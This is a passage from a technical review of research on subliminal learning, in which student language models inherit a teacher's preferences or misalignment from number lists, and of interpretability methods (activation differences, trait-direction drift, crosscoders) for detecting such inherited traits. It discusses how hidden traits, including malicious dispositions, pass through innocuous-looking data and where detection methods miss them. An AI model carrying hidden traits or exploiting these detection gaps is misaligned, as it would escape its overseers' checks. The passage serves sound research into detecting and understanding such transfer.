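Token position could also matter. Hadley and Gultepe added their steering vector at every position, so a student that imitates it should show it at every position, including in the middle of a number list. A system prompt may have its largest effect when the model has read the request and is about to answer, which is where Blank and colleagues measured v_teacher and tracked similarity. A student could reproduce that effect but show little of it while writing numbers.

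The choice of model is a weaker explanation. Blank and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B, using paraphrased text from a tiger-loving teacher, and found that a single vector accounted for much of the preference. This shows that prompted teachers can pass on a trait through a vector in this model. The experiment did not use number lists, however, so it doesn't directly contradict Hadley and Gultepe's Llama result.

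None of these differences fully explains why a single vector trained on a prompted teacher's numbers failed to pass on the preference. It may have failed because it was trained only to make the numbers more predictable, and the direction that does this best at one layer may have little to do with cats. This is plausible because Blank and colleagues found that adding v_teacher to Qwen at the start of the answer lowered the average prediction loss on the teacher's numbers from 0.727 to 0.682 per token. That was only about 32% of the improvement from putting the cat prompt itself in the context. The intervention therefore missed most of the prompt's effect on the numbers, and a vector trained only on prediction could fit some of the rest.

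*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, which also used prompted teachers, helps narrow the disagreement. It trained students of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes both text and images, on number lists alone. It defined each trait direction by contrasting concepts, much as Hadley and Gultepe did. For cats, for example, it subtracted the average activation for images of other animals from the average for images of cats. On unrelated images, the activations of 53 of the 56 students shifted towards their trait. The shift was small, averaging 5.44% of the distance between the activations for the two sets of images for animals and colours, and only 0.81% when students were trained on 10,000 number lists instead of 100,000.

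To test whether a constant shift could produce the effect, the experimenters averaged each student's activation change over text tokens and added that average to the original model's activations at every token. This moved the image representations 2.11 times as far towards the trait as training had. The movement was larger partly because they had measured the shift on text, where training changed the student more than on images. So a constant shift can produce the effect in students of prompted teachers, at least in this model.

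The same study shows that a real shift can be hard to interpret. It ranked 12,688 English words by their match with the constant vector. The trait wasn't in the top ten for any of the 30 students, and generic words such as "awesome" came first. With students that had other traits as a reference, the trait was in the top ten for 26 of the 30. This fits the idea that a large common component hid the animal in the experiments on Gemma and Llama. Probably, students of prompted teachers often acquire a constant shift, but much of it isn't specific to the trait.

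### An experiment that would settle it

The most direct test would apply both sets of measurements to the same students. Researchers could measure the shift in each of Hadley and Gultepe's prompted students, and in matching control students, at the start of the answer and over the number tokens. They would compare every shift with the prompt's effect and with the animal-concept vector, layer by layer. Then they would replace the student's component along its own average shift with the starting model's component and measure how much of the preference disappears.

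If the shift matched the prompt's effect and removing it eliminated most of the preference, different definitions and positions would explain the disagreement. If the preference survived removal of the shift at every layer and position tested, Gemma 2B and Llama would store it in a way that a constant shift doesn't capture. Training a single vector on a prompted Qwen teacher's numbers would complete the comparison. If that also failed, even though v_student works in Qwen, the failure in Gemma and Llama would be only weak evidence that they lack a trait vector.

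### Which tokens carry the signal

Earlier explanations of subliminal learning looked for the signal in the training data. Hadley and Gultepe describe one, token entanglement, which Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025. A language model's vocabulary is much larger than the width of its residual stream, so the output directions of different tokens must overlap. Raising the probability of "owl" can therefore raise the probability of an unrelated number such as "087". A teacher that favours owls writes "087" slightly more often, and a student that learns to write "087" also becomes more likely to write "owl". Prompting a model with "087" can also make it favour owls.

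Schrodi and colleagues later found that the trait still transferred when they left the entangled tokens out of training. They traced most of the effect to divergence tokens, the few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. Masking these positions during training mostly stopped the transfer, and training on them alone preserved it.

Neither explanation establishes what form the trait takes inside the student. Training on a handful of number tokens could change how the student processes everything it reads, or it could produce a narrow response only in certain contexts. Blank and colleagues similarly argue that these explanations locate the signal but don't describe how it changes the student.

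### Trait-direction drift

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, follow the signal from single examples to the finished student. For each number list r written in reply to a request p, they compute a preference gap:

G(p, r) = log P(r | trait prompt, p) − average of log P(r | neutral prompt, p).

The gap is positive if the model assigns the list a higher probability under the trait prompt than under neutral prompts. Individual lists can have a negative gap, but the average over lists written by the teacher cannot be negative, because it equals an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a non-negative measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The teacher's data are therefore evidence for the trait on average, even if each list is only weak evidence.

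The next step assumes that the model's log-probabilities have a simple structure. Liu and colleagues approximate log P(r | s, p) as the inner product of one vector ψ(s), which depends only on the system prompt s, and another, φ(p, r), which depends only on the example. The trait direction is then

d_trait = ψ(trait prompt) − average of ψ(neutral prompts),

and an example's gap is roughly its projection onto this direction. Drift is the distance that the student's behaviour under its default prompt moves along d_trait during training. They split the total drift after T steps into S_T, the accumulated push from the preference gaps, and N_T, everything else. If S_T is larger than the size of N_T, the student must have drifted towards the trait. This is close to bookkeeping, because N_T includes by definition whatever the gaps fail to explain, so the case for the mechanism depends on experiments.

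The direction d_trait describes how the probabilities of whole answers change, whereas v_student is a direction in the residual stream. A student could drift steadily along d_trait even if its activations change differently from one text to another, so evidence of drift doesn't establish whether an averaged activation difference will show the trait.

The experiments support gradual accumulation. At the start of training, the correlation between an example's gap and the drift caused by one update on that example was only between 0.05 and 0.27. Liu and colleagues also sorted the examples into ten groups by gap and trained one student on each group for 200 steps. The correlation between a group's average gap and its student's drift was between 0.77 and 0.85. Part of the increase is expected, because averaging hundreds of examples removes noise that weakens the correlation for single examples.

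In Qwen, the two groups with the largest gaps, out of six groups of 10,000 lists, produced students that named the owl in about 16% of answers. The other four produced rates below 1%. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where the top group reached 8.7%. Liu and colleagues also found that the five most influential tokens in a list account for about 67% of the total size of its gap for owls and 71% for malicious answers, which may explain why so few divergence tokens matter.

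To test whether the drift causes the behaviour, they penalised the student during training whenever its measured drift left a narrow range around zero. In Qwen the average owl preference fell from 30.7% to 1.7%, and misaligned answers fell from 29.5% to 6.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the numbers. As a control, they built the measure from the same questions with the animal labels shuffled. Penalising drift along the resulting direction also cut the owl preference, from 15.4% to 2.6% in that comparison, although a good deal of drift towards owls remained. Penalising drift along a random direction at right angles to the owl direction had little effect. The preference can therefore be suppressed without preventing drift along d_trait, which weakens the claim that this direction carries the preference.

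Drift also didn't match behaviour in other cases. Llama students of whale-loving teachers drifted clearly towards whales but named the whale in only 0.6% of answers, about the same as before training. This suggests that an internal measure could pick up a trait that behaviour doesn't yet show. But Llama students trained on numbers from malicious Qwen or Gemma teachers drifted further towards malice than students of a malicious Llama teacher, and none of them became noticeably more malicious. Drift alone is therefore weak evidence that a student has inherited a disposition. Computing it also requires prompts and answers that express the suspected trait, so researchers can use it only to monitor risks they already know about.

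## Can the averaged activation difference reveal the trait?

In the experiments on trait vectors, the researchers knew which animal they were looking for. Minder, Dumas and colleagues tested whether an investigator could read the trait from the average shift without knowing the purpose of the training or seeing its data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (ICLR 2026) introduces their method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). They examined only one student of subliminal learning, and ADL revealed its love of cats.

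### Computing the average

The investigator needs the student, its starting model and a collection of ordinary text that has nothing to do with the training. Minder and colleagues ran both models on 10,000 such texts and recorded the residual stream at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each text. In a model with 28 layers, the middle layer is layer 14. For each position j they then computed

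δ̄ⱼ = (1/10,000) Σₓ [h_student(x, j) − h_start(x, j)], for j = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4,

where x runs over the texts and h(x, j) is the vector at position j. This gives five vectors. With 10,000 separate texts, the part of the difference that varies from text to text shrinks by a factor of about 100.

Using the first few tokens probably helps too. A language model computes each position from that token and the ones before it, so at the start of a text there is almost no context to make the difference vary. In models trained on false facts, Minder and colleagues also looked at positions up to 128 and found that later positions generally carried less information, but still some. The most informative position varied with the model and the fact, so it makes sense to inspect all five when the trait is unknown.

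In two small models, later layers gave more tokens related to the training, but steering worked best from the middle layer.

### Turning a vector into words

ADL uses three tools to interpret the five vectors. Logit Lens treats an average difference as though it had come out of the model's last layer. It applies the final normalisation and the matrix W_U that converts residual-stream vectors into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

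p = softmax(W_U · norm(δ̄ⱼ)).

The most probable tokens are the ones the difference promotes most directly. This reading skips the second half of the network, so a concept that the later layers still have to convert into words can appear as noise.

Patchscope uses those later layers. The investigator gives the student a short prompt of repeated words, such as "man → man", "1135 → 1135" and "hello → hello" on separate lines, followed by a question mark. At the middle layer, they replace the question mark's vector with λδ̄ⱼ, where λ is a scaling factor, and record which tokens the student predicts next. With this prompt, the student tends to repeat whatever the last vector represents, so a vector for "cat" should make the word "cat" more likely.

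Minder and colleagues found that the example words influenced the result, so they used three sets of words and kept only the tokens that appeared among the top 16,384 for all three. They also scaled each difference to the typical length of the student's activations and tried 30 values of λ between 0.5 and 200. A language model, GPT-5 mini, which wasn't told what the student had been trained for, then picked the value that gave the largest group of tokens with related meanings. Still, this step selects values of λ at which a topic seems to appear, so a coherent list of tokens is weaker evidence than it would be without the search.

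The third tool is steering, in which the investigator adds αδ̄ⱼ at every token position while the student answers ordinary requests, such as planning a child's birthday party or writing a poem about rain. The student's activations already contain the shift from training, so adding more of it exaggerates the effect of training. A binary search finds the largest α at which at least eight out of ten test answers stay coherent. Minder and colleagues repeated the search on three test prompts and used the average α.

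The activation differences are rescaled to the same length before steering, whether the original shift was small or large. If a steered answer mentions cats repeatedly, that is therefore evidence about the direction in which training moved the student, but not about how far it moved or how often the student mentions cats without steering.

### The cat-loving student

The student was a Qwen2.5 7B model that Cloud and colleagues had trained on number sequences to love cats. Minder and colleagues display six of its top ten Patchscope tokens:

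| Rank | Token | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | arrow | 0.953 |
| 2 | line break | 0.012 |
| 5 | cat | 0.003 |
| 6 | double line break | 0.002 |
| 9 | tiger | 0.001 |
| 10 | kitty | 0.001 |

The arrow and line breaks are part of the prompt's pattern, where an arrow follows the first word on each line. The other three tokens name cats or a close relative. Together they have only about 0.5% of the probability, but Qwen's vocabulary contains more than 150,000 tokens, so three related animals would be very unlikely to reach the top ten by chance. An investigator who looked only at the most likely token would miss them.

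The same tool gave clearer results for models trained on text with an obvious subject. A Gemma model trained on false claims about baking gave "Culinary" a probability of 0.516, and a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice gave "stocks" 0.064. These numbers are only roughly comparable because the scaling factor is chosen separately for each model. Both models were trained on many examples about baking or investments, while the cat-loving student was trained only on numbers.

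Steering made the preference much more obvious. When Minder and colleagues asked for a clean two-sentence joke involving a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered student began, "Sure, here is a cozy cat coffee for the cat loving". The request didn't mention animals, so a reader could notice the references to cats without already suspecting a preference for them.

### Handing the interpretation to an agent

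A researcher who already knows the answer can easily read it into an ambiguous list of tokens. To avoid this, Minder and colleagues built an agent based on GPT-5 to interpret the results. The agent receives the top 20 tokens from Logit Lens and Patchscope at each of the five positions, along with one steered and one unsteered answer to each of 20 requests. It is instructed to form hypotheses from this evidence, test them by questioning the starting model and the student, and revise them. The agent has a fixed number of interactions, and a question sent to both models counts as one.

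Even with a budget of zero, the agent worked out that the student loved cats. It had already seen the prepared answers from the steered student, so it had more than tokens to work from. But it didn't have to think of asking about animals, and thinking of that is the main obstacle for an investigator who doesn't already suspect the trait.

Another language model graded the agent's description from 1 to 5, using the true purpose of the training and a set of criteria. For the cat-loving student, any mention of animals or related words earned a 2, and a 5 required stating that the model had been trained to love a specific animal. The description printed in the paper received a 5. It described the student as fine-tuned for "cat- and pet-centered content", which identifies the trait but wrongly suggests that the training data was about cats and pets. The criteria did not require the agent to mention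 the number lists or a teacher. The same description would fit a model trained on stories about cats, so the agent named the trait without establishing that the student had inherited it.

Minder and colleagues ran the agent five times on each of 33 fine-tuned models. They compared it with a black-box agent that received the unsteered answers to the same 20 requests and could query both models, but was not given the ADL results.

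| Agent | Interactions | Grade 2 or more | Grade 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Black-box | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with ADL results did better than a black-box agent allowed ten times as many interactions. This advantage also doesn't depend on a very capable agent. In a single run with the weaker GPT-5 Chat model, the agent with ADL and five interactions reached grade 2 or higher for 97% of the models tested, compared with 12% for the black-box agent with fifty interactions.

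However, only one of the 33 models was a student trained through subliminal learning. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, and six had learned to play a game in which they gave hints about a secret word. The overall figures therefore show that ADL is good at finding narrow training in general, but they would have hardly changed if ADL had failed on the cat-loving student.

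Grade 2 is also easy to reach. For a model trained on bad medical advice, the agent only had to say that the training involved medicine. With no interactions, the agent detected misaligned data or abnormal behaviour in three of the six models that gave harmful advice. Those models had a topic, such as extreme sports, that could help the agent find the harmful part. A student that had inherited misalignment from number lists would have no such topic, and Minder and colleagues did not test one. Their result with cats is therefore little evidence that ADL would reveal an inherited tendency to cause harm.

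### What a single student can establish

Minder and colleagues chose the cat-loving student because it was the only openly available one with a reliable preference for its target. That was sensible for a first test, since a method can't find a trait that the student lacks, but it means they tested ADL where the trait was strong. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* found a much smaller internal shift in students trained on fewer number lists, and ADL might not reveal a preference that faint.

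The 33 models also included no control student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher. As a baseline, Minder and colleagues separately applied Patchscope to the average activations of the starting model and the fine-tuned model. Across the models they studied, this produced far fewer relevant tokens than applying it to the difference. The baseline shows that the subtraction matters, but it can't show what ordinary training on numbers would add to the difference.

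Running the agent on a dozen control students and counting how often it names an animal would also measure how often it raises a false alarm. The agent is told in its instructions that the model has been fine-tuned and that the steered answers are very indicative of what the training was about, though it may return an inconclusive verdict. Blank and colleagues found that students can inherit a large shift with no recognisable trait, and an agent with these instructions might name a topic anyway.

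The success with Qwen also contrasts with Hadley and Gultepe's results, in which the averaged difference clearly indicated the animal for students of steered teachers but not for students of prompted ones. How they read the difference may explain part of this. They looked at which output tokens the average difference directly promotes, which is close to Logit Lens, and Minder and colleagues found that Logit Lens gave weaker results than Patchscope. Hadley and Gultepe also averaged over the tokens of number lists, whereas ADL uses the beginnings of unrelated texts. Applying Patchscope and steering to their prompted students would show whether the trait was absent from the average or only hard to read. The cat-loving student shows that ADL can work on an inherited preference, but how often it does is still unknown.

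### Overfitting as an explanation

A model can carry signs of its training even while processing unrelated text, and Minder and colleagues suspect that this is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its prediction error by representing baking all the time, whatever the text is about. The training data doesn't penalise this shortcut because it contains no text on other subjects.

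If this is right, the constant shift should make the model better at predicting its training data and worse at predicting other text. To test this, they ran the starting model and the fine-tuned model on the same text. At every position, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activation along δ̄ with the starting model's component, as Blank and colleagues did with their student vector.

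Suppose, for example, that δ̄ points along the first of two axes, the starting model's activation is (1, 5) and the fine-tuned model's is (4, 7). The new activation is then (1, 7). The causal effect of the shift on a set of texts D is the resulting change in prediction loss:

effect(D) = loss on D with the replacement − loss on D without it.

A positive effect means that the shift was helping.

The test used three false facts in each of three small models: Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 3 1B and a Llama 3.2 model. Removing the shift made all three models clearly worse at predicting the training documents. On general text, it made Qwen and Llama better at prediction and Gemma slightly worse. Replacing Gemma's activations along unrelated directions had about as large an effect. Minder and colleagues attribute this to how far training had moved Gemma's activations, which would make any replacement disruptive.

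To get the unrelated directions, Minder and colleagues took the difference between the starting model's activations at two random positions in chat data, and repeated this 64 times. These directions probably lie in the part of the space that the model uses. A random vector in a space of thousands of dimensions would be too weak a baseline, because it may have almost no influence on the model's later computation. Replacing activations along the unrelated directions generally had effects close to zero, so the effects on the training documents are specific to the averaged difference.

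This is good evidence that the constant shift improves the model's performance on the training data. It is less direct evidence of overfitting in the usual sense, where a model does better on its training examples than on new examples of the same kind. The test compares training documents with general text rather than with new documents about the same false fact. A model that had become better at text about baking in general could show the same pattern.

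Experiments that changed the training data also support the explanation. Training Qwen3 1.7B on fewer documents weakened the traces of two false facts, although the model also learned the facts less well. Mixing in unrelated text mostly removed the traces.

Minder and colleagues also tried to prevent the shift by retraining the three models on false facts while removing the five averaged directions from the middle layer at every training step. This weakened the traces only modestly, and the agent's grades moved in the intended direction for only one of the three models. The models apparently learned to represent the subject in other ways. Removing the directions that ADL finds therefore doesn't guarantee that a model no longer encodes what those directions revealed.

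### Does the explanation fit lists of numbers?

The causal tests used only models trained on false facts, whose training documents all share a visible subject. Number lists share a format but no subject, so the overfitting explanation most naturally predicts a constant shift towards digits and separators, and doesn't by itself predict one towards cats.

The explanation can also apply to the cat preference if the feature shared by the training examples can be hidden. Every list in the student's training data came from a teacher that prefers cats, and accidental connections between the concept of cats and certain numbers slightly changed which numbers the teacher wrote. If the student keeps its representation of cats active all the time, the same connections change its own predictions in the same way. It can then predict the teacher's numbers a little better on average, even though no list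 mentions an animal. The student would use a constant shift for the same reason as the model that learned about baking, except that the benefit comes from a side effect of the concept rather than its meaning.

Blank and colleagues saw a small improvement when they added the cat-loving teacher's vector to an untrained Qwen model. This result supports this version, because it shows that a cat-related shift can help predict numbers. But they derived that vector from number requests, so it may differ from the average that ADL computes on web text.

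Hadley and Gultepe tried to pass on a prompted teacher's preference through a single trained vector, but the preference did not transfer. Their result counts against applying this explanation to every student. It suggests that training can produce constant shifts that lower the loss on the numbers without carrying the trait.

Researchers could learn more by running the replacement test on the cat-loving student itself. They would replace the component along δ̄ and measure the loss on two sets of number lists, one from the cat-loving teacher and one from a neutral teacher. The loss should rise by about the same amount on both sets if the shift mainly encodes the number format, but more on the cat-loving teacher's lists if it encodes the teacher's preference. The difference between the two increases would probably be small, since the teacher's own vector improved the loss by only 0.045 per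 token, so the test would need many lists and several control directions.

One could test whether the average difference on unrelated text contains a cause of the student's animal preference by making the same replacement while the student answers questions about its favourite animal. The steered joke shows only that adding more of this direction produces text about cats.

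## Can crosscoders isolate the trait?

ADL averages over unrelated text, so it can miss a trait that affects only a student's responses to one subject. Crosscoders can in principle find such a trait, because they split activations into separate features and compare the two models on each one. Kassem and colleagues applied a modified crosscoder to a student that had inherited a preference for cats, and found features that respond to cats. These features may not represent the preference itself, and ADL did better when Kassem and colleagues compared the two methods.

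### From one model's dictionary to two

Crosscoders extend the sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs one model's activations as a sum of a few entries, called latents, from a large dictionary. The method assumes that concepts correspond roughly to directions in activation space, and that a model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions because only a few are active at a time. The dictionary therefore has more latents than the residual stream has dimensions.

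An encoder computes how strongly each latent is present in an activation, and a sparsity rule sets nearly all of these strengths to zero. A decoder then adds up the directions of the remaining latents to rebuild the activation. Training makes the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. Ideally, each latent represents one concept, which a person can recognise from the texts where that latent is strongest.

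A crosscoder does this for two models at once. It takes both models' activations at the same position of the same text, x_start and x_student, and computes

u = ½ (E_start x_start + E_student x_student)

z = u with all but its largest entries set to zero

x̂_start = D_start z and x̂_student = D_student z,

where the E matrices are encoders and the D matrices are decoders. Both models share the sparse code z, but each latent has a separate decoder vector for each model. The loss is the sum of the two squared errors:

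L = ‖x_start − x̂_start‖² + ‖x_student − x̂_student‖².

After training, the investigator compares the lengths of each latent's two decoder vectors. The relative decoder norm is

R = ‖d_student‖ / (‖d_start‖ + ‖d_student‖),

which is near 1 for a latent found only in the student and near 0.5 for a shared one.

Suppose activations have three axes, which represent numbers, cats and French. On some text, the starting model's activation is (4, 1, 0.2) and the student's is (4, 3, 0.4). If each of three latents measures one axis and averages it across the two models, the latents' strengths are 4, 2 and 0.3. Keeping the two largest and setting the third to zero gives the code (4, 2, 0). The number latent has the decoder vector (1, 0, 0) in both models, while the cat latent has (0, 0.5, 0) in the starting model and (0, 1.5, 0) in the student.

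The rebuilt activations are (4, 1, 0) and (4, 3, 0). Only the French part is missing, which leaves a loss of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. R is 0.5 for the number latent and 1.5 / 2 = 0.75 for the cat latent, so an investigator who ranked the latents by R would look at the cat latent first.

This works because the student represents cats three times as strongly as the starting model, and a pair of decoder vectors can represent a fixed ratio. Because both models share z, the pair can't represent a student that activates its cat concept on texts where the starting model does not. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an existing one that has become active in different places. This limitation matters for an inherited preference, since the student had a concept of cats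 before training.

R also doesn't measure direction. Two decoder vectors of equal length give an R of 0.5 even if they are at right angles. In crosscoders trained by Kassem and colleagues, the cosine similarity between a latent's two decoder vectors was typically only about 0.2. So an R of 0.5 doesn't mean that both models represent the latent's concept in the same way.

A crosscoder's latents may also miss a shift that is the same on every text. The crosscoders of Minder and colleagues add a constant vector, called a bias, to each model's reconstruction. The difference between the two biases can account for the entire shift, in which case no latent would show it. This is the part of the change that ADL reads. The equations of Kassem and colleagues have no bias terms, so in their version the shift has to pass through the latents.

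### Why a faint trait loses its place

Recent crosscoders mostly use a sparsity rule called BatchTopK. It keeps the nk largest latent strengths across a batch of n text positions and sets the rest to zero, so each position has k active latents on average. Because this limits how many latents can be active, training favours those that reduce the loss most.

Suppose a shared latent is active at 10% of positions and contributes a vector of length 3 in each model. Leaving it out would add 0.1 × (9 + 9) = 1.8 to the average squared error. Leaving out a trait latent that is active at 1% of positions and contributes a vector of length 1 in the student alone would add only 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. The crosscoder therefore reduces its error 180 times as much by learning the shared latent, even if the trait latent is the one that matters for safety. Kassem and colleagues argue that this is why ordinary crosscoders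 overlook the effects of narrow fine-tuning.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* supports this with artificial data. The experimenters generated activations for two imaginary models from 2,048 concepts, about 50 of them exclusive to each model, so they knew which concepts the models shared. Three kinds of crosscoder all learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones.

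### Concepts that only look exclusive

Earlier crosscoders used an L1 penalty, which adds a cost to the loss for every active latent:

λ Σⱼ fⱼ (‖dⱼ,start‖ + ‖dⱼ,student‖),

where fⱼ is the strength of latent j and λ sets the size of the penalty. Minder and colleagues showed that this penalty can make a concept that exists in both models look as though it belongs to only one. They describe two ways in which this happens.

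In complete shrinkage, the penalty reduces a latent's decoder vector to zero in the model where the concept is weaker. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length a to a model's activation and the crosscoder reconstructs it with length c. The crosscoder minimises (c − a)² + λc, which gives c = a − λ/2, or zero if a is smaller than λ/2. If λ is 1 and the concept contributes 3 in the student and 0.4 in the starting model, the reconstructed lengths are 2.5 and 0. R is then 1, although the student's true share is 3 / 3.4 ≈ 0.88. A student that only has a stronger preference for cats than the starting model would therefore appear to have acquired a new concept.

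In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with two latents, one for each model. A single latent of strength f with decoder vectors of length 1 in both models adds 2λf to the penalty. Two latents of strength f, each with a vector of length 1 in only one model, add the same amount, λf + λf. The penalty therefore doesn't favor keeping the concept in one latent, and after the split each latent looks exclusive to one model. Minder and colleagues found pairs of this kind whose decoder vectors pointed in exactly the same direction.

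To detect both errors, they developed a test called latent scaling. It takes the student's decoder vector for a supposedly exclusive latent and finds the multiple β that best explains the starting model's activations:

β_start = the β that minimises Σₓ ‖β f(x) d_student − h_start(x)‖².

The same calculation on the student's activations gives β_student. The ratio β_start / β_student is near 0 if the latent is present only in the student and near 1 if it is equally present in both models. Minder and colleagues also calculate this ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses. If the concept is in the missed part of the starting model's activations, the latent's vector for that model has shrunk. If it is in the reconstructed part, other latents already represent it.

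In tests on the pretrained Gemma 2 2B and the chat model made from it, most of the 3,176 latents that the L1 crosscoder labelled as exclusive to the chat model failed. With BatchTopK, most of the latents labelled exclusive passed. BatchTopK doesn't penalise the length of decoder vectors. It also limits how many latents can be active, and splitting a concept uses up two of them instead of one.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether ranking latents by decoder length identifies those that affect behaviour. They added latents to the pretrained model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much closer the output came to the chat model's own. On the early tokens of an answer, the higher-ranked half of the top 3,176 BatchTopK latents closed 50% of the gap, while the lower-ranked half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the ranking did not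 predict the latents' effect. A high R is therefore useful evidence in a BatchTopK crosscoder, but in an L1 crosscoder it needs a further test.

Even the BatchTopK dictionary was incomplete. Adding all its latents closed 59% of the gap over full answers, while adding the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder did not reconstruct closed slightly more. A faint inherited preference could remain in that part, where no ranking of latents would reveal it.

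### How Delta-Crosscoder favours differences

Kassem and colleagues modify a BatchTopK crosscoder in several ways to stop shared concepts from crowding out the effects of fine-tuning. They reserve 80% of the dictionary for differences between the two models and leave 20% for shared concepts. Each group has its own quota of active latents, and the shared group's quota is larger. A latent in the difference group therefore competes only with others in that group. In a student trained on number lists, though, a faint preference would still have to compete with the number format, which is also a difference.

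They also add a term called the delta loss, which rewards the crosscoder for predicting the activation difference Δ = x_student − x_start:

L_Δ = ‖Δ − (D_student − D_start) z_Δ‖².

Here z_Δ is the code with all shared latents set to zero, so only reserved latents can help predict Δ. In the example with three axes, Δ is (0, 2, 0.2). If the cat latent is reserved, it predicts (1.5 − 0.5) × 2 = 2 along the cat axis, which leaves a delta loss of 0.04. Without the cat latent, it would be 4.04. Kassem and colleagues multiply the delta loss by only 0.005, because larger weights made the crosscoder worse at rebuilding activations.

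The remaining change is to the training text. Kassem and colleagues took 200,000 general prompts, had the starting model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and ran both models on every prompt together with its answer. They call these contrastive pairs. A model trained to give risky financial advice will give it in its answers, so the effects of its training appear more often than in ordinary text. A student that likes cats but otherwise answers normally would rarely mention them, so its answers would probably help less in isolating an inherited preference.

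The contribution of each change is unknown. Kassem and colleagues tried leaving out the fine-tuning data and enlarging the dictionary, but they didn't report removing the delta loss, the reserved latents or the contrastive pairs one at a time.

### Results on the cat-loving student

For the Qwen2.5 7B student, they trained a dictionary of 17,920 latents on the middle layer, using about 200 million tokens. They ranked the reserved latents by relative decoder norm. For each of the top three, they read the texts that activated it most strongly, then steered both models by adding or subtracting its decoder vector.

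The texts that activated the latents most strongly contained cat words and number patterns closely matching the student's training lists. As the worked example with four models mentioned, one latent responded to both and another to numbers alone. Steering gave mixed results:

| Model | Prompts | Steering | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | General | Added or subtracted | Weak, inconsistent effects on the preference |
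| Starting model | General | Added | More mentions of animals, including dogs, cats and dolphins |
| Student | About its favourite animal | Subtracted | Avoids cats and claims no favourite animal |
| Starting model | About its favourite animal | Added | Affection for animals, including cats, dogs and elephants |

The suppressed preference is the best evidence that the crosscoder found something connected to the trait. But Kassem and colleagues report no rates for it, which prevents a comparison with the effect of removing Blank and colleagues' student vector. The student's claim to have no favourite animal would also fit a direction that represents animals in general, or having preferences at all. Asking the steered student for its favourite colour would help distinguish these possibilities.

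The effect on the starting model also points to animals in general, perhaps because the dictionary is too coarse to separate cats from other animals. When Delta-Crosscoder had about 114,000 latents instead of roughly 20,000, it split one or two broad latents for harmful behaviour into about six narrower ones. Kassem and colleagues don't report this test for the cat-loving student.

Or the student's own change may be broad, since students can also pick up related preferences. A reply in the comments on *Subliminal Learning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of students trained on owl numbers also coming to like other birds. A latent for animals in general would then describe what the student learned fairly accurately.

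Steering the starting model is weaker evidence than it may seem. That model already has a concept of cats, so adding a cat-related direction should make it write about animals whether or not training changed anything. Cat words among a latent's top texts are also weaker evidence than they may seem, since any good dictionary of a language model should contain a latent for cats. The difference between such a latent's two decoder vectors connects it to training, but Kassem and colleagues don't report the relative decoder norms of these two latents.

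Delta-Crosscoder's dictionary was also unusually poor for this student. Of its 17,920 latents, 64.2% were dead, meaning they had not activated in the last 10 million training tokens, compared with 8.3% for an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder with k = 200. Delta-Crosscoder explained 76.2% of the variance in the activations, about three to four percentage points less than the older variants. Kassem and colleagues state that their method does not increase the number of dead latents in most settings, but the cat-loving student is a clear exception.

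### The fine-tuning data

An investigator who has only the finished student doesn't have the number lists. Kassem and colleagues include the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training text by default when it is available, and they mention no exception for the cat-loving student. If the crosscoder was trained on the lists, some latents would be expected to respond to them. A crosscoder would probably learn number latents for a student whose teacher lacked the trait, too.

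They argue that the method does not need this data. When they left it out for emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour that follows training on narrow harmful data) and for a model trained on false claims about a Kansas abortion vote, the crosscoder still found the relevant latents. They did not repeat the test with the cat-loving student.

It is unknown whether Delta-Crosscoder would have found the cat latent without the number lists, and its success with the other models is little evidence that it would. Harmful advice and abortion policy appear in web text, in chat conversations and in the fine-tuned model's own answers, so the crosscoder can learn about them without the training documents. The number lists have no visible subject, and the preference for cats may hardly appear in general text.

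### How many models each method could explain

Kassem and colleagues compared Delta-Crosscoder with three older variants on ten fine-tuned models. Six gave harmful advice, two had learned false facts, one played a game in which it hid the word "gold", and one was the cat-loving student. They counted a model as explained if at least one latent was supported by both steering and the texts that activated it most.

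One of the older variants uses designated shared features (DSF). It sets aside some latents as shared, gives each one the same decoder vector in both models, and lets more of them be active. The other two are ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders with different values of k.

| Method | Models explained, out of ten | Cat-loving student |
|---|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 | Yes |
| DSF | 6 | Yes |
| BatchTopK, k = 200 | 5 as listed, 4 as counted | Yes, according to the list |
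| BatchTopK, k = 400 | 4 | No |

Two passages give different figures for BatchTopK with k = 200. One lists five models: three Qwen models that give harmful advice, the word-game model and the cat-loving student. The other gives the total as four. If four is correct, one of the listed models does not belong, and it could be the cat-loving student. The DSF result doesn't have this discrepancy.

At least one older variant, and probably two, therefore found the inherited preference in the subliminal case. This fits poorly with the claim by Kassem and colleagues that existing crosscoders consistently fail to find the relevant features after narrow fine-tuning. Delta-Crosscoder did succeed on four models that DSF missed, three Llama models that give harmful advice and one model trained on false facts about baking, but it had no such advantage in the subliminal case.

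Increasing k to 400, which allows more latents to be active at once, did not help either. The crosscoder did not detect the cat-loving student, and 57.8% of its latents were dead.

Kassem and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0% for Delta-Crosscoder and 40% for DSF, but they are counting models that a method failed to explain, which are false negatives. A false positive would be a latent that the method wrongly presents as an effect of fine-tuning. They found that usually only the highest-ranked of the three selected latents affected behaviour, so many of the others were false positives by the usual definition. They also ran Delta-Crosscoder on two identical models and it found no difference, but this doesn't show how often it would report a trait in a student that had inherited none.

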